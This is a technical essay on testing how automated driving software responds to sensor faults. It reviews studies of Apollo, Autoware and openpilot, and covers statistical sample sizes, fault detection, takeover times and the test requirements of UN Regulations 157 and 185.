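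Chance could also inflate the counts. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes tests of Apollo in the SVL simulator, a version of which FADE uses. Many of the failures were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo itself did not behave deterministically. Suppose the healthy car fails a scenario once in ten runs, the fault is harmless, and the search tries 40 versions of it. The one healthy run will probably pass, and there is about a one in five chance that more than five of the 40 faulty runs will fail, in which case FADE would wrongly attribute the failures to the fault. If the healthy car fails only once in 50 runs, this happens in fewer than one in 5,000 searches, so the threshold of five works well for scenarios that are nearly stable.

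Apollo tolerated an ageing lidar, with lost beams or noisy circuits, better than outside interference. Tian and colleagues suggest that the software adapts to gradual wear and gives the lidar less weight as it becomes less reliable. The experiment did not test this. Each run injected one fixed version of the fault into a short drive, so there was no gradual wear to adapt to, and the paper reports no measurements of the weights. A simpler explanation for the lost beams is that the remaining ones still measure correct positions, whereas turning the lidar shifts every point. The difference in tolerance is also small in places, with 60.8 violations for lost beams and 65.7 for strong light.

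FADE injects no radar faults. In the motorway car, the radar is the more precise source of distance, as the lidar is in Apollo. By analogy, a misaligned radar may be much more dangerous than a misaligned camera, but only a test with radar can confirm this.

### Silence and noise in Autoware

In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, Matos and colleagues (2025) used a smaller set of faults and a more informative classification. They ran Autoware in the CARLA simulator on an urban route with a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a final intersection. They tested five data sources, which were the lidar, satellite positioning, and three outputs of the inertial unit, which measures the car's rotation, acceleration and orientation. They made one source at a time either go silent or deliver severe noise, starting at one of five points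 on the route and continuing until the end, for a total of 50 runs.

They first made 25 "golden runs" in which the injection software added only the noise of a normal sensor, and Autoware completed all of them without incident. These runs are a good control because they also check the injection software, though 25 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

Every run with a fault ended in one of four ways. "OK" means the car completed the route. "Timeout" means it did not arrive within three minutes but neither crashed nor left its lane, which Matos and colleagues treat as failing safely. "Out" means it left its lane or route. The fourth outcome is a collision.

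When the lidar stopped sending data, the car drove on until it hit something in all five runs, but it came to a stop in all five when the lidar data was severely noisy. Noise was the worse fault for the gyroscope, which measures rotation. The car completed all five runs without gyroscope data, but with severe noise it crashed in three, left its lane in one and timed out in one. It completed all 30 runs with faults in the other three data sources.

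Detecting that a sensor has stopped sending data helps only if the software responds. Autoware's position filter ignored the missing gyroscope data and continued with positions obtained by matching lidar data to a map. When the gyroscope data was noisy, the filter used the false rotation rates between those matches. When the lidar data stopped, Autoware lost its main source of position and its only means of detecting obstacles, because the set-up had no radar and its camera was not working. The lidar results therefore show what happens when a car loses its only obstacle sensor, but they provide little evidence about whether fusion with a camera or radar would have prevented the collisions.

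Matos and colleagues repeated the gyroscope noise test another five times at each of the five starting points on the route. All 25 runs failed, with 14 collisions, six timeouts and five lane departures. The outcome varied between repetitions at every starting point, so a tester who ran the test only once could have recorded the same fault as either a safe stop or a crash.

"Timeout" still covers both a stop at the roadside and a stop in the middle of an intersection, and it does not record whether the car issued a warning. "OK" is similarly broad, because a car that never detects the fault can complete the route if nothing along it requires the missing sensor.

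### An oracle for the motorway car

A better oracle scores several outcomes separately. The version below is for the Level 3 car whose radar stops sending data and whose driver never responds. The tester chooses most of the limits.

| Score | Limit in the run with the fault |
|---|---|
| Collision | None; record the impact speed if there is one |
| Smallest time to collision | At least 1 s |
| Unnecessary braking | No deceleration above 5 m/s² while the lead car keeps its speed |
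| Required degraded mode | Transition demand within 0.5 s of the injection; speed reduced to 27 m/s within 5 s; later a standstill in the place the tester has defined |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the healthy run where the car stops 6 m behind the lead car, it falls to 1.7 s at its lowest. If a car brakes at *b* and stops a distance *d* behind a lead car that has already stopped, the smallest value is

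√(2*d* / *b*)

At 4 m/s², a limit of 1 s therefore corresponds to stopping 2 m short. *SimFusion* (2026) uses a limit of 0.5 s for a car that cuts in, which here would allow the car to stop only half a metre short. The oracle should also report the change from the healthy run, since a fall from 1.7 s to 1.1 s stays above the 1 s limit but shows that the fault has removed much of the margin.

FADE's formula for time to collision is not suitable as a limit. It adds the distance divided by the relative speed to the relative speed divided by the relative acceleration. One second after the lead car starts braking at 6 m/s², the gap is 57 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s. If the following car does not react, it will crash 3.5 s later, but the formula gives 10.5 s when all values are entered as positive.

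The usual definition of time to collision misses some dangers. If both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite whether the gap is 60 m or 5 m, so the tester should also record the true gap.

Testing for unnecessary braking requires separate runs in which nothing requires the car to brake hard. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations with a braking lead car in which a backup braking system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But only 18 runs required no braking, and the system braked in four of them. With so few runs, the true rate of false braking could be anywhere between about 6% and 48%. The scenario should also include a car behind. Its simulated driver may react faster than a real one, so the absence of a rear-end collision does not make hard braking acceptable.

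The separate scores distinguish responses that FADE's rules would confuse:

| Response to the silent radar | Collision | Time to collision | Unnecessary braking | Degraded mode | FADE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, slows down and stops on the hard shoulder | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Violation |
| Drives on without a warning; the lead car never brakes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | No violation |
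| Brakes at 8 m/s² at once and stops in its lane | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Violation |
| Drives on without a warning and hits the braking lead car | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Violation |

The tester should do equal numbers of healthy and faulty runs and report how many fail on each score. Suppose the car collides in none of 20 healthy runs and five of 20 faulty ones. If the fault made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the faulty group only about once in 42 experiments. If the car collided in just one faulty run and no healthy ones, the tester could not tell whether the fault caused the collision and would need more runs.

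## Finding the situations in which the fault is dangerous

A radar that sends no data for two seconds does no harm on an empty road, but the same dropout can cause a collision if the car ahead starts braking. Before comparing a faulty run with a healthy one, the tester has to find a scenario and a moment in which the fault matters, and these can be rare.

Suppose low sun has blinded the motorway car's camera, so only the radar can show the lead car braking. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s² at some point in a 20 s run. The following car brakes at 4 m/s², starting 0.55 s after the radar shows the lead car slowing. To stay safe, it must start braking within 0.75 s of the lead car, so the radar has to be working again within 0.2 s of the lead car braking. A two-second dropout is therefore dangerous only if it starts in the last 1.8 s before the lead car brakes. A random start time has a 9% chance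 of falling in this window. If the lead car brakes this hard in one scene out of 50, about one random run in 560 is dangerous.

Testing every combination of fault, start time, duration and scene quickly becomes impractical. The nine types of radar fault listed earlier have 33 variants: eight types at four severities each, plus silent failure, to which Possenti and colleagues give no severity level. With 20 start times (one per second), five durations and 50 scenes, that makes 165,000 runs, which take 38 days at 20 s each. Start times one second apart could still miss a dangerous period shorter than a second. If a fault can start with any radar message, 20 times a second, the total rises to 3.3 million runs, which take just over two years.

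### What a random sample can prove

A tester can instead choose the combinations at random. If a share *p* of them ends in failure, the probability that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%. In general, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

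A limit ten times tighter needs ten times as many runs:

| Upper limit on the share of failures (95% confidence) | Runs needed, all without failure | Time at 20 s per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7 days |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 1.9 years |

A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs instead of 299 to support the 1% limit.

In the example with the blinded camera, 300 random runs would have a 58% chance of missing the danger, because only 0.18% of runs are dangerous. The tester would then correctly report that the share is below 1%, without knowing that the danger exists.

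The limit holds only for the distribution of scenes that the tester sampled. If the lead car never brakes in those scenes, 300 passes are no evidence about braking. If the simulation is deterministic, repeating one scenario 300 times gives the same result each time and counts as one test. To estimate the risk on real roads, the tester has to sample each kind of scene about as often as it occurs there.

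Testers who inject faults don't have to wait for them to occur on the road. Concas and colleagues point out that confirming a very low failure rate by waiting can take billions of hours of driving.

### AVFI, Kayotee and DriveFI

Between 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of Illinois and the chip maker NVIDIA moved from injecting faults they chose themselves to predicting which faults would be dangerous. Their first tool, *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), dates from a 2018 workshop. It corrupts sensor data, hardware, message timing or the parameters of a neural network, and counts traffic violations per kilometre. In the preliminary tests, the simulated car had a single camera and therefore no sensor fusion. Delaying its driving commands by up to two seconds significantly increased the violations. The paper does not describe a method for predicting when a fault will do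 the most harm.

*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) traces a fault from the hardware through the software to the vehicle's motion and the surrounding traffic. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes Kayotee as an advance over AVFI because it can show where the system absorbs an error and can flip bits directly in the processors.

DriveFI, which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) present in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, added the prediction. It measures safety by the margin

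*δ* = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop)

where *d*(safe) is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*(stop) is how far it needs to stop. DriveFI looks for moments when the margin is positive without the fault and disappears with it:

1. The simulated car drives each scenario without a fault, while DriveFI records the main software variables and the car's motion in every frame.
2. For each frame and each possible fault, DriveFI sets the affected variable to its false value. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their recorded values.
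3. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of which variables influence which others, predicts the car's speed, heading and steering angle one step later. Its structure follows the driving software, and the researchers trained it on runs with and without random faults.
4. DriveFI calculates the new stopping distance from this prediction. If the margin is zero or negative, it adds the fault to a list for full simulation.

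In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another car cuts in and reduces the margin from 20 m to 2 m. A false throttle command of 0.6 instead of 0.2 at that moment uses up the remaining margin and causes a crash.

The researchers applied the method to Apollo in three urban scenarios. Each had 2,400 frames and 41 possible faults per frame, for a total of 295,200 combinations across the three. DriveFI selected 561 of them, and 460 (82%) proved hazardous in simulation, meaning the car came within 1 m of an obstacle or left its lane. The selected faults came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those in which a pedestrian first appeared in the software's object list or the car began to brake. One scenario, with no other vehicle in the car's lane, had no critical frames.

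By contrast, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards, so by the formula above, fewer than 0.06% of such injections are hazardous. The 460 hazards are a larger share, 0.16%, of the 295,200 combinations. Both figures can be right because the random injections came from a different distribution. They included 2,400 bit flips in a graphics processor while NVIDIA's software drove three motorway scenarios.

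Jha and colleagues report that DriveFI is 3,690 times as fast as exhaustive testing, taking four hours instead of 615 days. However, the 615 days cover one scenario, while the four hours cover all three and leave out the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. Correcting for both gives a factor of about 760, before counting the runs used to train the network. The number of hazards DriveFI missed is also unknown, but simulating a random sample of the combinations it rejected would help to estimate it.

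These results support the search method but are less useful for designing a test of sensor loss. The set-up had cameras and a lidar but no radar, and the selected faults most often targeted the throttle command (24%) and the input to the motion controller (18%), both of which come after fusion. Each selected fault also lasted only one frame, whereas the loss of a radar persists.

### False radar data in openpilot

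Openpilot, open-source driver assistance software from Comma.ai, combines a radar and a camera, as the motorway car does. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested it in a simulator with a car that started at 60 mph (97 km/h) behind a slower or braking one. They compared two ways of timing faults, using 5,640 runs for each.

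The guided runs used conditions, worked out in advance, under which each driving command would be unsafe. Accelerating, for example, is unsafe if the car is closing in on a lead car less than two to three seconds ahead. The program injected the fault when such a condition arose and removed it when the condition ended. In the random runs, the fault began at a random time and lasted until the end of the run.

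A hazard meant getting too close to the lead car, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane. Hazards occurred in 35.8% of the guided runs in which the fault became active and in 29.0% of the random runs. Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that guided injection covers hazards better, though they call for larger experiments. However, in more than a third of the guided runs, the condition never arose and the program injected nothing. Including those runs, only 23% of guided runs led to a hazard, fewer than with random timing. The results for radar faults are also mixed:

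| Radar fault | Hazards, guided | Hazards, random |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors added to the data | 154 of 432 (36%) | 260 of 480 (54%) |
| Lead car missing | 9 of 108 (8%) | 39 of 120 (33%) |
| Ghost vehicle | 34 of 155 (22%) | 88 of 620 (14%) |
| No radar data | 9 of 19 (47%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Total | 206 of 714 (29%) | 391 of 1,240 (32%) |

A likely reason is that the random faults lasted longer. A fair comparison would give both groups faults of the same duration and change only the start time. The difference for missing radar data could be due to chance, because there were so few runs.

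In the experiment, false camera distances caused no hazards in 1,537 runs, but false radar distances caused hazards even when the camera's distances were correct. Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that openpilot relied mainly on the radar and that the camera data could not correct the radar data. The 1,537 runs therefore show only that the fusion made little use of the camera's distance, not that it tolerates a faulty one.

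When the radar data stopped, openpilot warned the driver and gave up control without first slowing the car. Erroneous data were harder to detect. Across all fault types, openpilot gave no alert in 31% of the guided runs that ended in a hazard and 54% of the random runs that did.

### When the fusion software chooses the wrong sensor

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, searched for crashes in which openpilot used the wrong data even though one sensor was right. Their tool, FusED, changes the traffic, weather and light until the simulated sensors disagree, without injecting any faults.

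The version of openpilot that Zhong and colleagues tested had simple fusion rules. Below 4 m/s with a vehicle close ahead, it used the nearest radar object. Otherwise, it treated the road as empty unless the camera reported a vehicle with more than 50% confidence. If the camera did, openpilot used data from the matching radar object, or from the camera if there was no match. Zhong and colleagues also tested a Kalman filter method from the software company MathWorks.

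One study defines a fusion fault as a moment when the fused result is wrong by more than 4 m in distance, 1 m sideways or 2.5 m/s in speed, while at least one sensor's output is within all three limits. It defines a fusion error as a crash caused by the fusion method.

Each scenario has 76 adjustable values: 11 for each of six other vehicles, eight for the weather and two for the light. A genetic algorithm runs 50 scenarios, combines and alters the most promising ones, and repeats this for ten generations, or 500 simulations in total. It favours scenarios in which the car crashes or nearly crashes, and in which fusion faults fill much of the last 2.5 s.

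To find out whether the fusion caused the crashes, the researchers replayed every crash and replaced the fusion method for those last 2.5 s. The replacement always used the sensor reading closest to the true value, which is available in the simulator. If the car no longer crashed, they counted the crash as a fusion error.

To rule out other differences between the two runs, the researchers made the simulator and openpilot exchange data in fixed steps, so that computing delays could not affect the result. They then repeated 100 runs that had ended in a crash and 100 that had not, and all 200 ended as before. By the formula above, fewer than 1.5% of such repeats would end differently.

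FusED found more than 150 fusion errors on a straight local road and a curved highway. In one, a car ahead changed lanes, hit another car and blocked the road. The radar located the blocking car accurately, but the camera's confidence was 49.9%, so openpilot treated the road as empty and hit the car. In another, the camera overestimated the distance to the lead car, and openpilot matched that estimate with radar data from a vehicle in the next lane. The MathWorks method discarded an accurate radar reading of a car cutting in because the car was not yet in the lane.

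Across the four combinations of road and fusion method, the search found 23% to 65% more fusion errors than the better of random sampling and a genetic search that ignored fusion faults. Each figure is an average of only three searches.

The replays show only that the sensors delivered data good enough to avoid the crash. A practical fusion method might not have used that data, because a real car has no information about which sensor is closest to the truth. Zhong and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the MathWorks method to track vehicles moving towards the car's lane. The new version avoided 137 of 182 crashes without access to the truth. The researchers did not check whether it caused new crashes.

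Rubaiyat and colleagues found that openpilot relied too heavily on a faulty radar, while Zhong and colleagues found that it disregarded a correct radar because of the camera. They tested versions 0.4.2 and 0.8.5, so a result for one version may not hold for a later one.

### Later searches and injected hallucinations

Among later tools, FADE uses a genetic search to vary the parameters of sensor faults, and Yuan and Kurdahi use a language model to write fault scenarios. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) searches for the most damaging bits to flip in openpilot's neural network, then searches the 6,000 time steps of a 60 s drive for the most damaging moment to flip them.

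The framework that Nascimento and colleagues first published in 2025 runs a fixed set of 200 error conditions about 50 times each, rather than searching for dangerous situations. The errors, which the researchers call hallucinations, are in the planner's list of vehicles. The framework doesn't distinguish errors by the component at fault, because a missing vehicle has the same effect on the planner whether the cause was a dead radar or a software error.

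Besides the missing vehicles and delays reported earlier, they tested four other errors at their simulated intersection. The odds of a collision rose by a factor of 4.9 with a blind region, 2.5 when the positions of all vehicles were rotated, and 2.2 with a false vehicle. Wrong distances raised the odds by a factor of 1.5, but that increase could be due to chance.

The averages don't show how much the odds depend on the situation. Turning the positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but no turn to the left had a clear effect, probably because all the crossing traffic came from the left. Removing or inventing the first vehicle in the queue multiplied the odds by 6.1, but doing so with the third reduced them to about a quarter. A delay of 0.6 s tripled the odds, and one of 0.3 s had no clear effect.

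Fifty runs per condition are too few to judge each condition separately. Even if a condition had no collisions, the upper confidence limit on its collision rate would be 5.8%, and the car collided in about 1% of runs without injected errors. Nascimento and colleagues therefore pooled conditions into groups of at least 450 runs. The errors were injected after fusion, so the results can rank the errors that fusion needs to prevent but cannot show whether it prevents them.

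### Combining searched and random tests

A search avoids runs that will probably pass, so the share of its runs that fail is not a failure rate. In DriveFI, 82% of the selected faults were hazardous, but they made up only 0.16% of all combinations. Even 0.16% is not a failure rate for real roads, because it counts every fault and frame equally, and some are far more common than others. The 3/*n* limit also does not apply when a search finds no failures, because its runs are not independent and may all cover the same few situations.

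A tester can use the search to divide the situations into groups and then sample each group at random. Suppose a search suggests that a radar dropout is dangerous mainly when the lead car brakes hard within the next two seconds. Traffic recordings show that 0.5% of randomly timed dropouts would meet this condition. The tester then runs new random samples:

| Situation | Share of dropouts | Runs | Failures | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
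|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking within 2 s | 0.5% | 300 | 120 | 45% |
| All others | 99.5% | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Weighting each limit by its group's share gives an overall upper limit of about 0.32% (0.005 × 45% + 0.995 × 0.1%). Confidence in this figure is at least 90%, not 95%, because either limit could be wrong. The best estimate is 0.2%, nearly all of it from the first group.

An ordinary random sample of 3,300 dropouts would contain about seven failures and give a limit of about 0.4%, so the gain in precision is small. But 120 failures provide much more evidence about the causes than seven do. Jha and colleagues similarly suggest injecting random faults only in the critical frames that DriveFI has found.

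The tester has to take the shares from traffic data and leave the failures found during the search out of the calculation. Those failures are still useful as permanent tests for later software versions. However, a version that passes them may have been fixed only for those cases, so the tester should repeat both the search and the random sample after every repair to the fusion.

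## Testing fault detection and the fallback manoeuvre

Once a tester has found a situation in which losing the radar is dangerous, they need to test whether the car can handle it safely. The car must detect the fault, choose a response, warn the driver or slow down, and then hand over control or stop. Each step can pass its own test, for example one that triggers the stop with a button, while the whole sequence takes too long. Some runs should therefore time the full sequence, from the injected fault to the standstill.

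### What to time

| Moment | Source of the timestamp |
|---|---|
| Fault begins | Injection equipment |
| First missing or wrong data reach the fusion software | Log at the software's input |
| Software declares a fault | Fault memory or diagnostic message |
| Software chooses a response | Planner's log |
| Warning starts and escalates | Camera and microphone in the cabin |
| Driver looks up, grips the wheel and takes control | Cabin camera, steering sensor, system status |
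| Car slows or changes lane | Independent motion sensor |
| Car stands still with its hazard lights on | Motion sensor and outside camera |

The car's log records when the software triggered a warning, and the cabin camera records when the warning appeared. All recorders need the same clock. The example car needs 0.55 s to detect a silent radar and brake, and the tighter limit is 0.75 s, which leaves a margin of 0.2 s. A 0.1 s difference between two recorders' clocks would make half of that margin uncertain.

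The legally required recorder may not be enough. A June 2026 proposal for the UN's new global technical regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images to be recorded from 7 s before an event to 7 s after it. The example car needs at least 17.5 s from fault to standstill if its driver does not respond, so a 14-second recording cannot show the whole sequence.

### How a car notices a radar fault

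A timer detects missing messages. Many radar chips check for faults inside the radar by feeding a copy of the transmitted signal directly into the receiver. The chip compares the result with its expected strength, and a weak signal points to an ageing amplifier. The copy usually bypasses the antenna and the cover, so this self-test passes even if mud covers the radar. To check the self-test, a tester has to create a fault inside the chip, for instance by lowering the receiver's gain.

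Software can infer that a radar's cover is blocked when echoes, such as those from the road surface and crash barriers, are weaker or fewer than usual. An empty road produces a similar pattern, so the software has to wait before it decides. A tester should therefore block the radar both on a road lined with barriers and on one with almost nothing beside it.

Stationary objects can reveal a misaligned radar. If the car travels at speed *v*, a stationary object at an angle *θ* from its path approaches at

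*v* cos *θ*

When a car drives at 30 m/s, a lamp post 30° to the left of straight ahead approaches at 25.98 m/s. A radar turned by 1° reports the post at 31°, where a stationary object should approach at 25.72 m/s. The difference of 0.26 m/s is small but measurable over many posts. A post 30° to the right appears at 29° and gives nearly the same difference with the opposite sign. This distinguishes a turned radar from a wrong speedometer reading, which shifts both sides in the same direction. Objects almost straight ahead help little, because at 5° the difference is only 0.05 m/s. The method needs time and roadside objects, so it is better suited to detecting a bracket that bends over months than one a stone has just knocked out of place.

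The remaining method is to compare the radar's readings with those from the camera or lidar, which can reveal a false distance that the radar's own tests do not detect.

### Coverage, delay and false alarms

Three quantities describe a fault detector's performance. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the total failure rate that comes from faults the detector catches, so a common fault counts for more than a rare one. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to its detection. The false alarm rate is the number of times per hour the detector reports a fault in a healthy sensor.

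Coverage doesn't measure how quickly faults are detected. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it has 0.75 s before braking must take effect. The planner and the brakes use 0.4 s of that, leaving 0.35 s for detection. In the invented test below, the tester injects each fault in proportion to how often it is expected to occur, and every fault either hides the lead car or puts it in a dangerously wrong position.

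| Radar fault | Injected | Detected | Detected within 0.35 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Distance suddenly 20 m too long | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| Blocked cover | 200 | 198 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 100 | 92 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 (99%) | 690 (69%) |

The detector has 99% coverage, but it detects 31% of the faults too late. It may be impossible to detect blockage and misalignment faster, in which case the fusion algorithm has to keep the car safe until they are detected. A slow detector can still be adequate for a fault that develops slowly, so the tester should set a separate time limit for each fault.

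A detector can also stop the car too often. In the earlier example, software that reported a conflict after five failed comparisons in a row raised a false alarm about once in 47 hours. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, that makes about 213 unnecessary transition demands a day. If one driver in 100 does not respond, about two fault-free cars a day stop on the motorway. At the rough Californian estimate of three sensor failures per million hours, the fleet would have about one real failure a month.

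Requiring seven failed comparisons instead of five reduces the false alarms greatly, but makes small errors much harder to find:

| Failures in a row | One false alarm in | 20 m error detected after | 5 m error detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 hours | 0.25 s | 1.5 minutes |
| 7 | 18,700 hours | 0.35 s | 27 minutes |

These figures are based on independent noise, which real cameras do not have, so the tester has to measure the false alarm rate on ordinary drives. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 18,700 hours, the tester needs about 56,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. A developer can collect these hours by running the detector in cars on the road without letting it act.

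### Latent and intermittent faults

A latent fault is one that nobody notices until a second fault occurs. If the timer that detects missing messages has stopped working, the car drives normally until the radar stops sending messages. A failed spare radar is another example. If a spare fails once in 100,000 hours and the car never checks it, there is a 5% chance that it has failed after 5,000 hours of driving. If the car checks it before every one-hour trip, the chance at any moment is about one in 200,000.

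To test for latent faults, the tester disables the timer or the spare and checks whether the car reports this at the next start. In a second run, the tester disables the same part, then cuts off the radar's output while the car is moving, to see what happens if the start-up check fails too.

Software that reacts only to three missed messages in a row cannot detect some intermittent faults, such as a loose connector that drops two of every three messages. If it instead reacts to three misses among the last ten messages, it detects this fault at the fourth message, after 0.2 s. The tester should then try patterns just below the new threshold, such as two misses in every ten.

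If the radar recovers while the car is responding, United Nations Regulation 157 does not let the car cancel the transition demand. The demand ends only when the driver takes over or the minimum risk manoeuvre starts. After the manoeuvre, the system switches itself off, the car must not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start. If the driver takes over earlier, the system can be reactivated only if it passes a self-check and no failure affects it.

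The regulation does not specify how long the data must be healthy before reactivation. A developer might choose 60 s, and a tester should then let the fault return after 59 s and after 61 s. Another useful test is to restore the radar while the car is braking. If the old track and the new radar data differ by several metres, the car could release the brakes at the wrong moment.

### What Regulation 157 makes authorities test

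The annexes of the regulation divide the tests between a safety audit, a test track and public roads:

| Test | Conditions | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in one unit | Simulated output signals imitate an internal failure in at least one unit | The response matches the manufacturer's hazard analysis |
| Transition demand after a failure | The tester may induce errors on the track | Demand immediately after detection, escalation within 4 s |
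| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Driver does not respond | Start after at least 10 s, aim of no more than 4 m/s², hazard lights, end only at standstill or takeover |
| Lane change during the manoeuvre | Only for systems that can change lane | Normally no start in the first 3 s, aim of no more than 1 m/s² sideways |
| Braking lead car | Whole speed range, up to 130 km/h; lead car brakes at 6 m/s² or more to a standstill | No collision |
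| Public road | No faults | Normal operation within the rules |

The first row is a fault-injection test, but the authority is required to run it on only one unit, which need not be the radar. An approval therefore does not prove that anyone tested the vehicle with its radar disabled. The authority also must not test several simultaneous failures, which rules out the two-fault test for latent faults. Simulation can support the audit but cannot replace the track and road tests.

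The regulation does not require a test that combines the first row with the fifth, although authorities may add tests. A car can avoid a braking lead car when its radar works, and respond correctly to a silent radar on an empty track, but still fail when the lead car brakes while the radar is silent. The developer therefore has to test that combination.

The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) examined whether a person needs to watch the road while an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) drives. It covered the original version, limited to 60 km/h. The assessment accepts that a car stopped in its lane is a risk to vehicles approaching from behind, and calls the minimum risk manoeuvre the final option if the driver does not respond to a transition demand. The government proposed to reduce this risk by legally requiring drivers to respond.

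The assessment lists an audit of the safety documents, a physical check of the warnings and controls, and a demonstration drive as evidence on this point. A legal duty may make some drivers more attentive, but it has no effect on a driver who has fainted. The danger is also greater at 108 km/h than at the speeds the government assessed.

### Regulation 185 and simulated evidence

UN Regulation 185 leaves more of the test design to the manufacturer. A test table in one of its annexes includes fallback to a mitigated risk condition, according to an amendment on GlobalAutoRegs. The June 2026 proposal for the parallel global technical regulation calls for a description of how the system responds to failures, whether by fallback operation, redundancy, different types of sensors or removal of functions. The proposal's detailed provisions for track tests apply when confirmatory track testing takes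 place or an authority requires it.

No fixed number of fallback tests counts as sufficient. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a European Commission proposal from April defines "sufficient" by the scope of the tests on the fallback response and encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the total number. The proposal removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. This gives manufacturers useful freedom, since a driverless shuttle and a motorway car need different tests. But 20 varied scenarios without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 14%, which an assessor should know when reading the justification.

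The June proposal would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation. This requirement is justified because simulations can miss failures that occur in physical tests. For Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, Leggett and Calcroft compared simulated and physical tests of a Toyota with adaptive cruise control in *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*. When another car cut in, the simulated Toyota consistently braked gently and avoided a collision, but in some physical tests the real one did not respond. Its sensors were working, and a sensor fault would probably make the car's behaviour even harder to simulate accurately.

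Leggett and Calcroft also propose a consumer rating for automated lane keeping. System failure makes up 40% of the "safety backup" score, which is 20% of the total, so it counts for 8% of the overall rating. They expect regulation to cover most of this subject, which is optimistic because Regulation 157 requires little testing.

### Covering the sensors of assisted cars

The most specific sensor test is for Level 2, where the driver remains responsible. Under its *AD Test and Assessment Protocol* (2024), Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, tests every sensor used for driver assistance. Testers cover the radar with absorbing material and block the cameras and lidars, first fully and then partly.

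| When the tester blocks the sensor | What the car must do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting the car | Refuse activation after 2 minutes of driving | 8 |
| While driving with assistance off | Refuse activation after 2 minutes | 4 |
| While driving with assistance on | Cancel assistance within 2 minutes | 8 |

A visual warning within 5 minutes earns another two, one and two points respectively, for a total of 25 per sensor. If the manufacturer declares that losing a sensor has no effect, the testers cover that sensor and repeat a test with a stationary car ahead or an S-shaped bend. A car that passes gets 20 points, plus five if it alerts the driver to the blockage.

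This test can identify a car that never detects that its radar is covered. It is much less useful for checking the time limit in the motorway example, because a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 3.6 km in two minutes. The main test does not require a lead car, and a car that continues in a degraded mode gets no points. Withholding points is reasonable for Level 2, where Euro NCAP wants to stop drivers relying on weakened assistance, but it would be a poor rule for a Level 3 car, which has to keep driving until somebody takes over.

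A separate test measures how the car responds when the driver becomes unresponsive. The car travels at 80 km/h on an empty track, and the test driver lets go of the controls. The car earns 20 points if it keeps steering while it comes to a controlled stop or slows to a very low speed, and up to five more if it changes lane towards the emergency lane. The sensors work normally throughout, so a car could get full marks in both tests even if it couldn't stop safely after losing its radar. Euro NCAP's later protocol, *Assisted Driving*, keeps a section on system failure.

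### How long drivers take

Regulation 157 gives the driver at least 10 s to take over before the minimum risk manoeuvre, but most people in experiments need less. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 s. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster in urgent situations.

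Some drivers respond much more slowly than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people resume control in a driving simulator when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s, and reading a magazine made them slower. A few drivers would therefore take over after the car had already begun to stop, so tests should include takeovers during the fallback manoeuvre.

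A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 s of warning before an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions. Simulator drivers also know that nobody can get hurt and that something is likely to happen, so their takeover times may not match those of a driver who has used the system for months without a fault.

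Under Regulation 157, a driver can take over by holding the wheel while looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. This shows that the driver is attentive, but not that the driver understands the situation. The tester should therefore record how hard the driver brakes, how well the car stays in its lane and how small the gap becomes over, say, the next 20 s.

None of these times is short enough if the fault hides a hazard. Suppose the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² just as the radar stops sending data, the warning starts after 0.25 s, and the driver then needs 2.7 s to take over, the average in the experiments. By then the driver has to brake at 9.7 m/s² to avoid a collision, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A driver who needs 4.5 s takes over after the crash. The car must therefore handle the first seconds by itself.

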